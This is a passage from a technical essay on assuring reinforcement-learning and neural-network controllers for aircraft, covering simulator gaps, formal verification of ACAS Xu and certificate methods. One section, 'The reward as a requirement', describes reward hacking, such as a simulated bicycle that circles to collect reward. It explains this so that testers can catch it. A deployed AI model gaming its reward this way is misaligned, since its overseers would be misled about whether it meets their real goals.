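A policy's action at one moment affects the state it observes at the next. If the aircraft climbs, the intruder appears lower, and the intruder's pilot may also react to the climb. Successive states therefore depend heavily on one another, so a 20-minute flight with one decision per second counts as a single trial even though it contains 1,200 decisions.

Engineers can still use the 3/*n* rule if they count whole flights or encounters as trials. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further with a method that runs a fixed policy repeatedly on each of a sample of tasks, calculates a conservative performance figure for each task, and combines these into a guarantee for a new task from the same distribution. The guarantees stayed informative on fairly complex control problems. Statistical guarantees are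 therefore possible despite feedback, but each trial takes more resources and the result applies only to one frozen policy in one environment.

The tie to one policy is a real burden. In Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, the quantity that training maximises is

*J*(θ) = ∫ ρ_π(*s*) *r*(*s*, π_θ(*s*)) d*s*

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, *r* is the reward and ρ_π describes how often the policy π visits each state, with later visits counting for less. When developers change θ, they change the actions and also the distribution over which they are averaging. The corresponding formula for a perception network contains a distribution of images that stays the same when the weights change.

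Suppose an old collision-avoidance policy climbs early, so only 0.1% of the states in its flight records have less than ten seconds left. A retrained policy waits longer and spends 5% of its time in such states. It chooses badly in 2% of them and in 0.01% of all others. Replaying the old records through the new policy suggests about 1.2 bad choices per 10,000, but in flight the rate would be about 11. The replay estimate is too low, even though the records are genuine and the calculation is correct, because the records contain the states that the old policy reached.

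In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), changing the policy's inputs or its sequence of training tasks usually meant retraining from scratch. Once one policy had intercepted stationary virtual targets in real flight, the researchers stopped developing others so that the results of their flight experiments would remain comparable. An applicant who finds a fault late in testing faces a similar but more awkward choice, because correcting the fault makes the earlier flights much weaker evidence.

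### No correct label for an action

Whether an image contains an intruder does not depend on the network processing it, but whether "climb" is the right action in a given state depends partly on what the policy will do afterwards. When an intruder is 25 seconds away, climbing may be right if the policy keeps climbing, but a mistake if it reverses after five seconds. Razzaghi and colleagues give the standard definition of an action's value as the expected total reward after taking the action and then following a particular policy. If retraining changes the later choices, the value of the first one therefore changes too.

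In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted an existing assurance method for supervised learning to RL. They found that "safe" is hard to define for a single pair of state and action, so testers should judge whole sequences. In their version, the development team writes a training plan and an internal test plan instead of dividing a data set into training and test sets. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see.

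The experiment used a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. The second column of results comes from runs that started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
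| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met the requirements on average but not in a difficult part of its operating conditions. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks for both the failures and the passes. With 250 trials, the sampling error on 57.6% is about six percentage points, so that result does not show that the policy falls short of 60%. The safety requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the tests report an average. Many individual runs could exceed that limit even with an average of 15.5.

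An advantage of testing outcomes is that a collision is easier to recognise than a mislabelled image. But each encounter produces only one outcome, which does not show which of the preceding decisions was at fault.

### How a small error grows

If a policy meant to hold an aircraft level issues commands that average 30 feet per minute too high, and its state omits the assigned altitude, the aircraft will be 600 feet too high after 20 minutes. A reviewer looking at any single command would probably see nothing wrong.

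Research on imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions, explains how such errors can compound. The training data cover the states that the expert visits. According to *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), a small copying error takes the vehicle slightly away from those states, into ones where the network has had less training and is likely to make larger errors.

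Suppose a policy network makes a bad decision with probability ε per step while it stays in familiar states. In the worst case, one bad decision leads to a state so unfamiliar that every later decision is bad as well. Summed over *T* steps, the expected number of bad decisions is then at most about ε*T*²/2. With ε = 1 in 10,000 and *T* = 1,200, that is 72. A perception network with the same error rate would make 0.12 mistakes on average in 1,200 independent images.

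Feedback can also shrink errors. If the policy observes its altitude and steers back towards the assigned one, the 30-feet-per-minute bias produces only a small constant offset. Ordinary autopilots depend on this. Whether errors grow or die out depends on how the policy and the aircraft interact, so a list of the policy's errors on recorded states is not enough to determine it.

The obvious remedy is to run the learned controller, collect the states it visits and ask the expert for the right action in each, but this means letting an unapproved controller steer. In the vehicle-control study, only controllers already certified as stable collect such data. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even if the network matched the expert exactly, gaps in the vehicle model, random disturbances and unexpected starting conditions would still shift the distribution.

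### What the simulator leaves out

A developer who has flown three billion clean hours in a simulator still needs to know how much the simulator differs from the real aircraft and its surroundings. A common measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most *e* in total variation.

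Now imagine a flight of *T* steps that takes place entirely in the simulator, with a frozen policy. Replace the last step with a real one. The probability of any event, such as a collision at some point in the flight, changes by at most *e*. Replace the step before it as well, and the probability changes by at most *e* again. After *T* replacements the whole flight is real, so

|P_real(event) − P_sim(event)| ≤ *T* · *e*

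For a 20-minute flight with one decision per second, *T* is 1,200. If *e* is one in a million, the bound is 0.0012. However many clean flights the simulator produces, a developer can conclude from this argument only that fewer than about 1.2 real flights in 1,000 end in a collision. The allowed rate of catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, or one in three billion flights of this length, which is 3.6 million times lower. To meet that limit, *e* would have to be about 3 in 10¹³.

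Even one in a million is an extremely strict standard for a simulator. Suppose gusts make an aircraft's height after one second vary with a standard deviation of one foot, and the simulator reproduces this variation perfectly but gets the average height slightly wrong. To keep *e* at one in a million, the error in the average must be less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A simulator without random variation does worse. If it predicts 10,000.0 feet and the aircraft is at 10,000.1, the two distributions do not overlap and *e* is 1.

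For most such discrepancies, the bound is far too pessimistic. It assumes every difference pushes towards the collision, whereas a working controller corrects an error of a tenth of a foot at the next step. It also counts all 1,200 steps, though another aircraft may be nearby for only 30 of them. And it uses the simulator's worst error over all states, including those the policy never visits.

However, the bound can be almost exact when the simulator omits something. Suppose the real altitude sensor has a one-in-a-million chance per second of freezing, the simulator does not model this, and the policy crashes the aircraft whenever the sensor freezes. The probability of a crash in 1,200 steps is then 0.0012 to within a tenth of a percent. Simulation results alone cannot show whether the gap between simulator and reality consists of harmless discrepancies or of a frozen sensor.

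A bound on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities would be more useful for rare events. If every transition is at most 1.001 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then any event over 1,200 steps is at most 1.001¹²⁰⁰, or about 3.3, times as likely. One collision per ten billion simulated flights would then mean at most about 3.3 per ten billion real flights. But the simulator must assign some probability to everything that can happen, because a single missing hazard makes the ratio infinite.

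Researchers mostly acknowledge this gap. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) tests a policy that supervises a small drone's autopilot, entirely in simulation, and acknowledges that simulators tend to make a system look more robust than it is in flight. The work on multi-task guarantees described above leaves transfer from simulation to reality for future research. In the interception project, the researchers found a bug in their simulator, and the policy did less well in the corrected version than its training results had suggested. More trials in the faulty simulator would have made the performance estimate more precise without correcting the error.

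### The reward as a requirement

Training optimises the reward exactly as the engineers wrote it, so the reward acts as a requirement even if nobody has reviewed it as one. A policy can then earn a high reward while doing something its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

In a 1998 paper, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The policy learned to ride in circles near the starting point. On a circle 60 metres across, each lap brings the bicycle up to 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it back again. The policy received a reward for the first half of each lap and no penalty for the second, so it could accumulate reward indefinitely by circling.

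The reward for Imrie and colleagues' vehicle does not have this loophole. Its progress term is the distance to the goal before the step minus the distance after it, so every metre lost cancels a metre gained and a full circle earns nothing. However, their formula subtracts a cost from the progress term and lists the cost of a collision as −10, which, taken literally, gives the vehicle ten points for hitting the obstacle. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained vehicle hit the obstacle in well under a tenth of the trials. But one wrong sign in the reward used for training would reverse a safety requirement, and structural coverage of the network would not reveal it.

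Even a reward with the right signs implies an acceptable level of risk. With the first section's penalties of 10,000 points for a collision and 5 for a manoeuvre, a policy manoeuvres only if doing so lowers the collision risk by more than 0.0005. Lowering that threshold to one in a billion would require a collision penalty of five billion points, and such a large and extremely rare penalty makes training very difficult. Engineers can instead set a separate limit on expected safety violations and maximise the reward within it. This makes the requirement explicit and easier to review, although the limit still applies to an average, usually measured in a simulator.

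Testers therefore need measures that do not come from the reward. Imrie and colleagues want targeted tests for reward hacking and give a hypothetical case in which the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could meet all three requirements this way and still damage its cargo. The vehicle would pass a test based on those requirements, so someone has to watch what the policy does and notice that a requirement is missing.

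### How far perception has the same problems

Perception does not satisfy the assumptions either. The runway detector helps guide the aircraft, so its errors affect where the camera takes the next picture. Images from one approach are not independent. Cima and colleagues' definition of supervised learning includes a term for noise in the labels, and Durand and colleagues used outside annotators and checked their work by sampling. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test cannot confirm an error rate of one in 10,000 unless someone re-examines every disagreement between the detector and the labels.

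Perception systems also lack proof that their test data match the conditions they meet in service. The MLEAP Consortium tried a range of methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative, and found that all of them give fuzzy information that experts must interpret.

I think the reply is right about independence. The sensible unit to count is the flight in both cases, though people have been tempted to count something smaller. For distribution shift, the two cases differ in degree, depending on how much the component can move the aircraft. The conventional checks around the runway detector weaken the feedback, while a policy that flies the manoeuvre has no such checks unless engineers add them.

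A noisy label is an imperfect measurement of a fact, and more careful annotators can improve it. There is no fact about whether an action is correct until someone specifies the rest of the policy. Developers can therefore reuse a well-protected set of test images for the next version of a detector, but they need new flights to test the next version of a policy.

The feedback comes from choosing manoeuvres in a closed loop, not from training by RL, so the regulatory categories fit the problem rather badly. EASA's 2024 guidance can cover networks that copy a computed table, such as those in MLEAP's collision-avoidance case, even though they choose manoeuvres in a closed loop as an RL policy does. The research behind that guidance is also mostly about the training method. A NASA report on assurance evidence for aircraft, for instance, concentrates on static networks trained offline by supervised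 learning.

A test of individual outputs can miss losses that add up over many decisions. In the earlier example of a copied table, score errors of up to 6 points can lose up to 12 points per decision. Over a 60-second encounter with a decision every second, the total loss can reach 720 points. At 10,000 points per collision, that is equivalent to raising the probability of a collision by 7.2 percentage points.

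## What can be proved about a learned policy

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification instead of sampling inputs. This is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof does not require engineers to count failure-free trials or assume how often each input occurs, but it does depend on the model, property and set that people choose.

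Most of this work on aircraft controllers concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks researchers analyse were trained to copy a computed table, which is supervised learning, not RL. This makes little difference to the proof methods, because a verifier works on the finished weights regardless of how they were trained.

### How the ACAS X table came about

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, uses a large set of hand-written rules. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues investigated generating the collision-avoidance logic automatically from models of the aircraft, its sensors and the intruder. The ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, takes this approach.

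The calculation, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. This example uses the earlier penalties of 10,000 points for a collision and 5 for a manoeuvre, and divides height into blocks. An aircraft that continues stays in its block with probability 0.8 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.1 each. An aircraft that climbs or descends moves one block in that direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in its block.

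With one second left and the intruder in the same block, continuing has an average penalty of 8,000 points, and climbing has one of 5 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,005. Climbing is better, so this state's value is 1,005. One block above the intruder, climbing is again best, with a penalty of 5. With two seconds left and the intruder in the same block, climbing has an average penalty of 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,005 = 110 points, compared with 805 for continuing. The calculation never lists whole trajectories, because each state's value already includes the best later decisions.

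*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a problem with as many as 10 million states. A desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes and produced a 300-megabyte table.

ACAS Xu needs a larger table because it advises turns. Its state has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the table's size as 120 million states with five scores each. That takes over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. Older certified avionics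 can hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores, which shrank the storage to 2.4 megabytes. They penalised errors more heavily if these could change which advisory ranked first. The first network still gave a different advisory from the table in 2% of states and ran 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time bracket. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, the difference is about 21 near mid-air collisions in 1,470, which could easily be chance.

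### Checking one network over a region

Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which have two modes: they pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero. If each neuron's mode were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, far too many for a verifier to try.

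*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that makes the network violate the property. If a complete search finds none, the property holds throughout the region. The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, and repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each of the neuron's modes. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

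These are their results on ACAS Xu, with the times for the searches that finished:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores well | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 h |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 h |
| Intruder directly ahead: always a turn (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 h and 3 h |
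| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
| Three further regions with consistent advice | 1 each | Proved | 6 to 50 h |

The last violation revealed a real disagreement with the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. They may well be right, but a certification authority would want the requirement settled before anyone attempted the proof.

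Verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Later tools gain speed by calculating bounds first. For example, a network might add two neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), for inputs between −1 and 1. Each neuron is at most 1, so the simplest bound on the output is 2. A verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by splitting the input range at zero, because on each side one neuron is zero and the other is at most 1.

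The winner of this year's verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter bounds of this kind with splitting and runs on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools. Eleven teams had entered by mid-July, compared with eight in the previous edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, and researchers are still extending Reluplex, for example to image-processing networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

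The largest network described in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties to be proved about it concern small changes to individual photographs, so a network's size is a poor guide to how much of an operational design domain (ODD) a proof can cover. Katz and colleagues also tested this kind of local robustness on ACAS Xu. The slowest of these proofs covered a small neighbourhood of a single input and took four hours.

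### From one decision to a whole encounter

A network can satisfy all its local properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision. For example, one proved property is that the networks advise a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead. Networks that alternated every second between "strong left" and "strong right" would always satisfy this property, but the aircraft's heading would swing back and forth by three degrees and it would fly almost straight at the intruder.

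To rule this out, a proof has to include the aircraft's motion. The direct way is to copy the network once for every decision and connect the copies through the equations of motion. For a 60-second encounter, this increases the number of ReLUs from 300 to 18,000, which is too many for most tools to handle.

Reachability analysis tracks the set of possible states one step at a time. Suppose an aircraft is between 90 and 100 feet above its assigned altitude, and the controller removes a fifth of the error at each step. The first correction is between 18 and 20 feet. If a tool subtracts the two ranges without recording which correction belongs to which altitude, it gets 70 to 82 feet, whereas the true range is 72 to 80. The calculated range has widened from 10 feet to 12, while the true range has narrowed to 8. After ten steps, the calculated range is 62 feet wide and the true one about 1 foot.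 Practical tools therefore keep track of how the correction depends on the state, but some excess usually remains, so a calculated set that includes a collision may be a false alarm.

### Collisions in the early ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They began with every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each advisory, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, then ran the network on those earlier states and discarded any in which it would not have issued that advisory. The search ends when no states remain, which proves safety, or when it reaches a state outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, which means an encounter can begin there and end in a collision.

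Running the network on every possible state is impossible, so Bak and Tran rounded its inputs to a grid. They divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into the path.

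Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, but a slow aircraft can still move far enough to avoid a fast intruder. An intruder flying at 1,000 feet per second takes about a minute to cover 60,760 feet. In that time, an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second covers 6,000 feet, twelve times the required miss distance. In another case, the intruder was fairly slow, and the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

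Random simulation also found some collisions but missed much of the dangerous region. For encounters at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. In 150 million simulations, no colliding aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, only about one simulation in 21 million ended in a collision.

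Bak and Tran proved safety after restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second they again found a collision. An applicant could use such a result to shrink the ODD, but the proven range starts at about 600 knots, and few uncrewed aircraft fly that fast.

The proof applies only to networks with rounded inputs, so the aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way. It also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they close 2,400 feet between checks, enough to pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

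These results concern an early prototype, not the published ACAS Xu standard. The standards body RTCA published that standard in late 2020, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*.

### What closed-loop tools can handle in 2026

Other researchers had earlier used forward reachability to prove safety for a simplified system related to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran report that this took 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds, their backward method verified the rounded version of the larger networks in 61 seconds. The choice of method matters a great deal, but collision avoidance suits the backward search unusually well because the networks have few inputs and the equations of motion are linear during each one-second step.

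The annual competition for closed-loop tools recorded speed-ups of up to tenfold on some problems in 2024 (*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). In 2026, it applied four tools to the same 12 problems as in 2025 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One problem involves a vertical collision-avoidance system with nine networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. After a "clear of conflict" advisory, the pilot in this model may choose among several accelerations, so a proof has to cover all of them.

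Many of the starting sets are tiny. In one problem, a controller must keep a cart with a rotating weight inside a four-dimensional box for 20 seconds. The starting set is one fortieth as wide as the box in each dimension, so filling the box would take 2.56 million such sets. In a car-following problem, the proof covers only the five seconds after the car in front brakes. One of the four tools, immrax, also models the controller as acting continuously, although most of the controllers issue commands at fixed intervals.

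### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate avoids following the system through time. It is a function *V* that assigns a number to each state, and the proof has to examine only one step from each state. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its goal. It is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step. A barrier function shows that a system stays out of danger. It is low in the starting states and high in the unsafe ones, and no step can carry the system across the threshold between them. (Engineers can also use barrier functions in flight to filter a controller's commands.)

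Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two. Let *x′* be the state that follows *x* under the policy. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, the certificate must satisfy three conditions:

1. *V*(*x*) ≤ β for every starting state.
2. *V*(*x*) − *V*(*x′*) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with *V*(*x*) ≤ β.
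3. *V*(*x*) ≥ α for every unsafe state.

If *V* starts at or below β, it can only decrease until the system reaches the goal, so it never reaches α. If *V* also has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε, so the system must reach the goal in a finite number of steps.

Take the altitude controller that removes a fifth of the error at each step, so that *x′* = 0.8*x*. The aircraft starts within 100 feet of its assigned altitude, the goal is to get within 10 feet, and an error of 200 feet or more is unsafe. Let *V*(*x*) = |*x*|, β = 100 and α = 200. Outside the goal, *V* falls by 0.2|*x*|, which is more than 2 feet, so all three conditions hold with ε = 2. The aircraft reaches the goal within 45 steps. (In fact it needs at most 11.)

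If a gust can push the aircraft 3 feet per step in either direction, an error of 100 feet still falls to at most 83 feet, and the aircraft stays out of danger. But an error of 11 feet can rise to 11.8 feet, so the second condition fails and the aircraft is not guaranteed to reach the goal.

### A docking controller trained with its certificate

Finding *V* is easy in one dimension but hard when the network controls a realistic vehicle, so Mandal and colleagues train a second network to learn it. Their test case is a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit, which is about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity.

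The first policies were trained by RL alone, and each was tested in 4,000 simulated approaches. A policy with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of the runs. One with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in every run. By the 3/*n* rule, 4,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.075%.

The researchers used a smaller policy for the proofs, with two layers of 20 neurons, and a certificate network with two layers of 30. After initial training with RL, they trained the two networks together until both met the conditions on the training data. The verifier Marabou then searched for states that violated the conditions. Whenever it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again. The final policy is only partly a product of RL, since the later training optimised the certificate's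 conditions instead of a reward.

The basic method succeeded in one of 25 attempts, each with a limit of 12 hours. It improved when the researchers fixed the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, so the network did not have to learn them. This worked for starting positions in a square up to 6 metres wide. For larger starting areas, they trained a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. The first certificate covers a small area around the target, and each later policy only has to bring the spacecraft into the area that the previous certificate covers.

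A chain of five policies reached a square 22 metres wide in 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. Unlike the simulations, this result covers every starting state in the declared set and an approach of any length. However, an applicant would have to certify all five policies and the rule that switches between them.

### Where the proofs stop

*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues) states that formal verification is possible if the inputs and outputs are restricted, the component is not too complex, and both the component and its properties can be expressed mathematically. The docking controller meets these conditions, but its proof depends on a simplified model of orbital motion, and the proved margin for error is extremely small.

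If *V* changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the state, and the real spacecraft ends each step within a distance *d* of the model's prediction, *V* still falls by at least ε − *L* · *d*. Mandal and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁷. If *L* is 1, the guarantee allows a position error of less than a tenth of a micrometre per step. A thruster that delivers 0.01% less than its rated force of one newton would put the spacecraft about four micrometres off after a second. The actual decrease in *V* may be much larger in most states, but the proof establishes only ε. An applicant would need to include such disturbances in the model and prove the conditions again with a useful margin.

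The ACAS X table depends on its model in the same way. In a simplified version that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the best action with less than five seconds left is to give no alert, because no alert could help. Kochenderfer and colleagues did not model approaches to parallel runways, and in those encounters ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. One benchmark in the 2026 network competition replaces a small drone's equations with a neural network that approximates them. A stability proof for that benchmark applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

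Each additional state variable multiplies the number of states. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the difficulty of scaling dynamic programming to more dimensions. One more variable with ten values would turn the 120 million states of ACAS Xu into 1.2 billion. Its designers avoid this growth for multiple intruders by having the system score each one separately, up to 30 at once, and then combine the scores. A proof about encounters with one intruder does not cover the combined decision. Julian and colleagues show a simulation in which ten aircraft pass one another safely, but that is a single example.

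Rounding can undermine a proof that is correct on paper. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct result. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules require an exact counterexample to overturn a proof, and the organisers check it with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still give different results on other systems. An aircraft's computer is one such system. Bak and Tran's method has an advantage here because engineers could run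 the finite set of rounded inputs on the flight computer itself.

Finally, a verifier checks only the properties people give it, exactly as written, so it would accept a property with the wrong unit. Sasaki and colleagues' description of the vertical collision-avoidance problem lists climb rates of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute, as in TCAS.

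Missing properties are harder to notice. While developing the ACAS Xu networks, Julian and colleagues discovered that the table itself often marked an encounter as clear before the threat had passed and then had to issue another turn advisory. None of their original performance measures covered this, so they added one that did and updated the table. Even with a proof that they matched the old table perfectly, the first networks would have had the same fault.

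## What can be proved about rules and reasoning systems

An engineer can read a rule such as "if an intruder is head-on, turn right", unlike the weights of a neural network. But expert agreement with each rule is not enough to assure a symbolic system. The three rules in the first section were each sensible, yet together they left a case uncovered. Proof is good at finding such faults. It helps much less when the rules are consistent and cover every case, but tell the aircraft to do the wrong thing.

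### Six rules with four faults

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft avoids others by turning. Its sensors supply four yes-or-no facts: whether the intruder is close (closing and less than 35 seconds away), whether it is head-on, whether it is large, and whether the aircraft itself is near an aerodrome. The knowledge base has six rules:

1. If the intruder is close, it is a threat.
2. If a threat is head-on, turn right.
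3. If there is a threat and the aircraft is near an aerodrome, turn left.
4. If a threat is head-on and large, turn right.
5. If there is a threat, switch to avoidance mode.
6. If the aircraft is in avoidance mode, treat the intruder as a threat.

Rules 2 and 3 are simplified from the British Rules of the Air, which require a right turn when two aircraft meet head-on and left turns near an aerodrome unless the pilot has other instructions. Webster, Fisher and colleagues studied both rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, partly because the rules can conflict. An engineer might add rule 6 to stop the threat from switching on and off during a turn.

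Static checks find faults without running the system. To find conflicts, a checker compares every pair of rules and flags those whose conditions can be true at the same time but whose conclusions are incompatible. Six rules make 15 pairs, and two of these pairs conflict. Rule 3 clashes with rules 2 and 4 because a head-on threat near an aerodrome triggers both a left and a right turn. The checker can detect this only if someone has specified that an aircraft cannot turn left and right at once.

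The same comparison shows that rule 4 is redundant. It has the same conclusion as rule 2 and the same conditions plus one more, so deleting it changes nothing. Keeping it is harmless until someone corrects rule 2 but forgets rule 4, which can then still produce the old error.

To find loops, the checker draws an arrow from each fact to every fact that a rule derives from it. If one rule derives "avoidance mode" from "threat" and another derives "threat" from "avoidance mode", the arrows form a loop. An engine that keeps its facts from one second to the next will then never take the aircraft out of avoidance mode, because each fact lets the engine derive the other even after the intruder has gone. An engine that works backwards from a question can get stuck, because to establish whether there is a threat it must check whether avoidance mode is on, which in turn depends on whether there is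 a threat.

Gaps are harder to find because they concern combinations that no rule mentions. With *n* yes-or-no conditions there are 2ⁿ cases, so the four conditions here give 16. In eight of them the intruder is not close. Its size never affects the turn, so the other eight reduce to four:

| Threat head-on | Near an aerodrome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Turn right |
| No | Yes | Turn left |
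| Yes | Yes | Turn right and turn left (conflict) |
| No | No | No turn (gap) |

At one microsecond per case, a computer needs 18 minutes to check every combination of thirty true-or-false conditions and about 36,500 years for sixty. Engineers therefore use a solver to check whether there can be a threat and no turn. The solver can often eliminate huge numbers of cases together, although no known method is fast for every rule base. Comparing rules in pairs takes little computation, since 1,000 rules make only about half a million pairs. But it raises false alarms about conditions that never occur together, and it misses conclusions that conflict only after further rules have fired.

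### How the firing order changes the result

When a threat is head-on near an aerodrome, the direction the aircraft turns depends on the inference engine. If the engine fires rules 2 and 3 in the order listed, and each new turn command replaces the last, the aircraft turns left. If the engine stops after acting on the first turn rule that applies, the aircraft turns right. The rules and facts are the same in both cases, so approving a knowledge base means little without approving the engine that will run it.

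Sometimes the order in which rules are applied makes no difference. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty. If it is both, it ends up neither hungry nor thirsty, whichever it does first. Computer scientists call such rules confluent, and Gall and Frühwirth developed a way to check for this in programs written for ACT-R, a system that simulates human thought. Loops can also arise from an agent's actions, without any circular rule. Another toy agent in the paper measures out two litres using a three-litre and a five-litre jug, and its ACT-R version may get stuck in a loop because ACT-R does not evaluate long-term outcomes.

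Webster and colleagues planted an ordering fault in their program to test whether a verifier would catch it. The program normally gave a head-on object priority over navigation. When they removed that priority, the aircraft began to turn right but then turned left to follow its route. The verifier found the fault when they checked the rule about turning right.

### Model checking a rational agent

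The verifier in that test was a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests a property in each. If air traffic control may grant or refuse clearance, for example, the checker follows both branches. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

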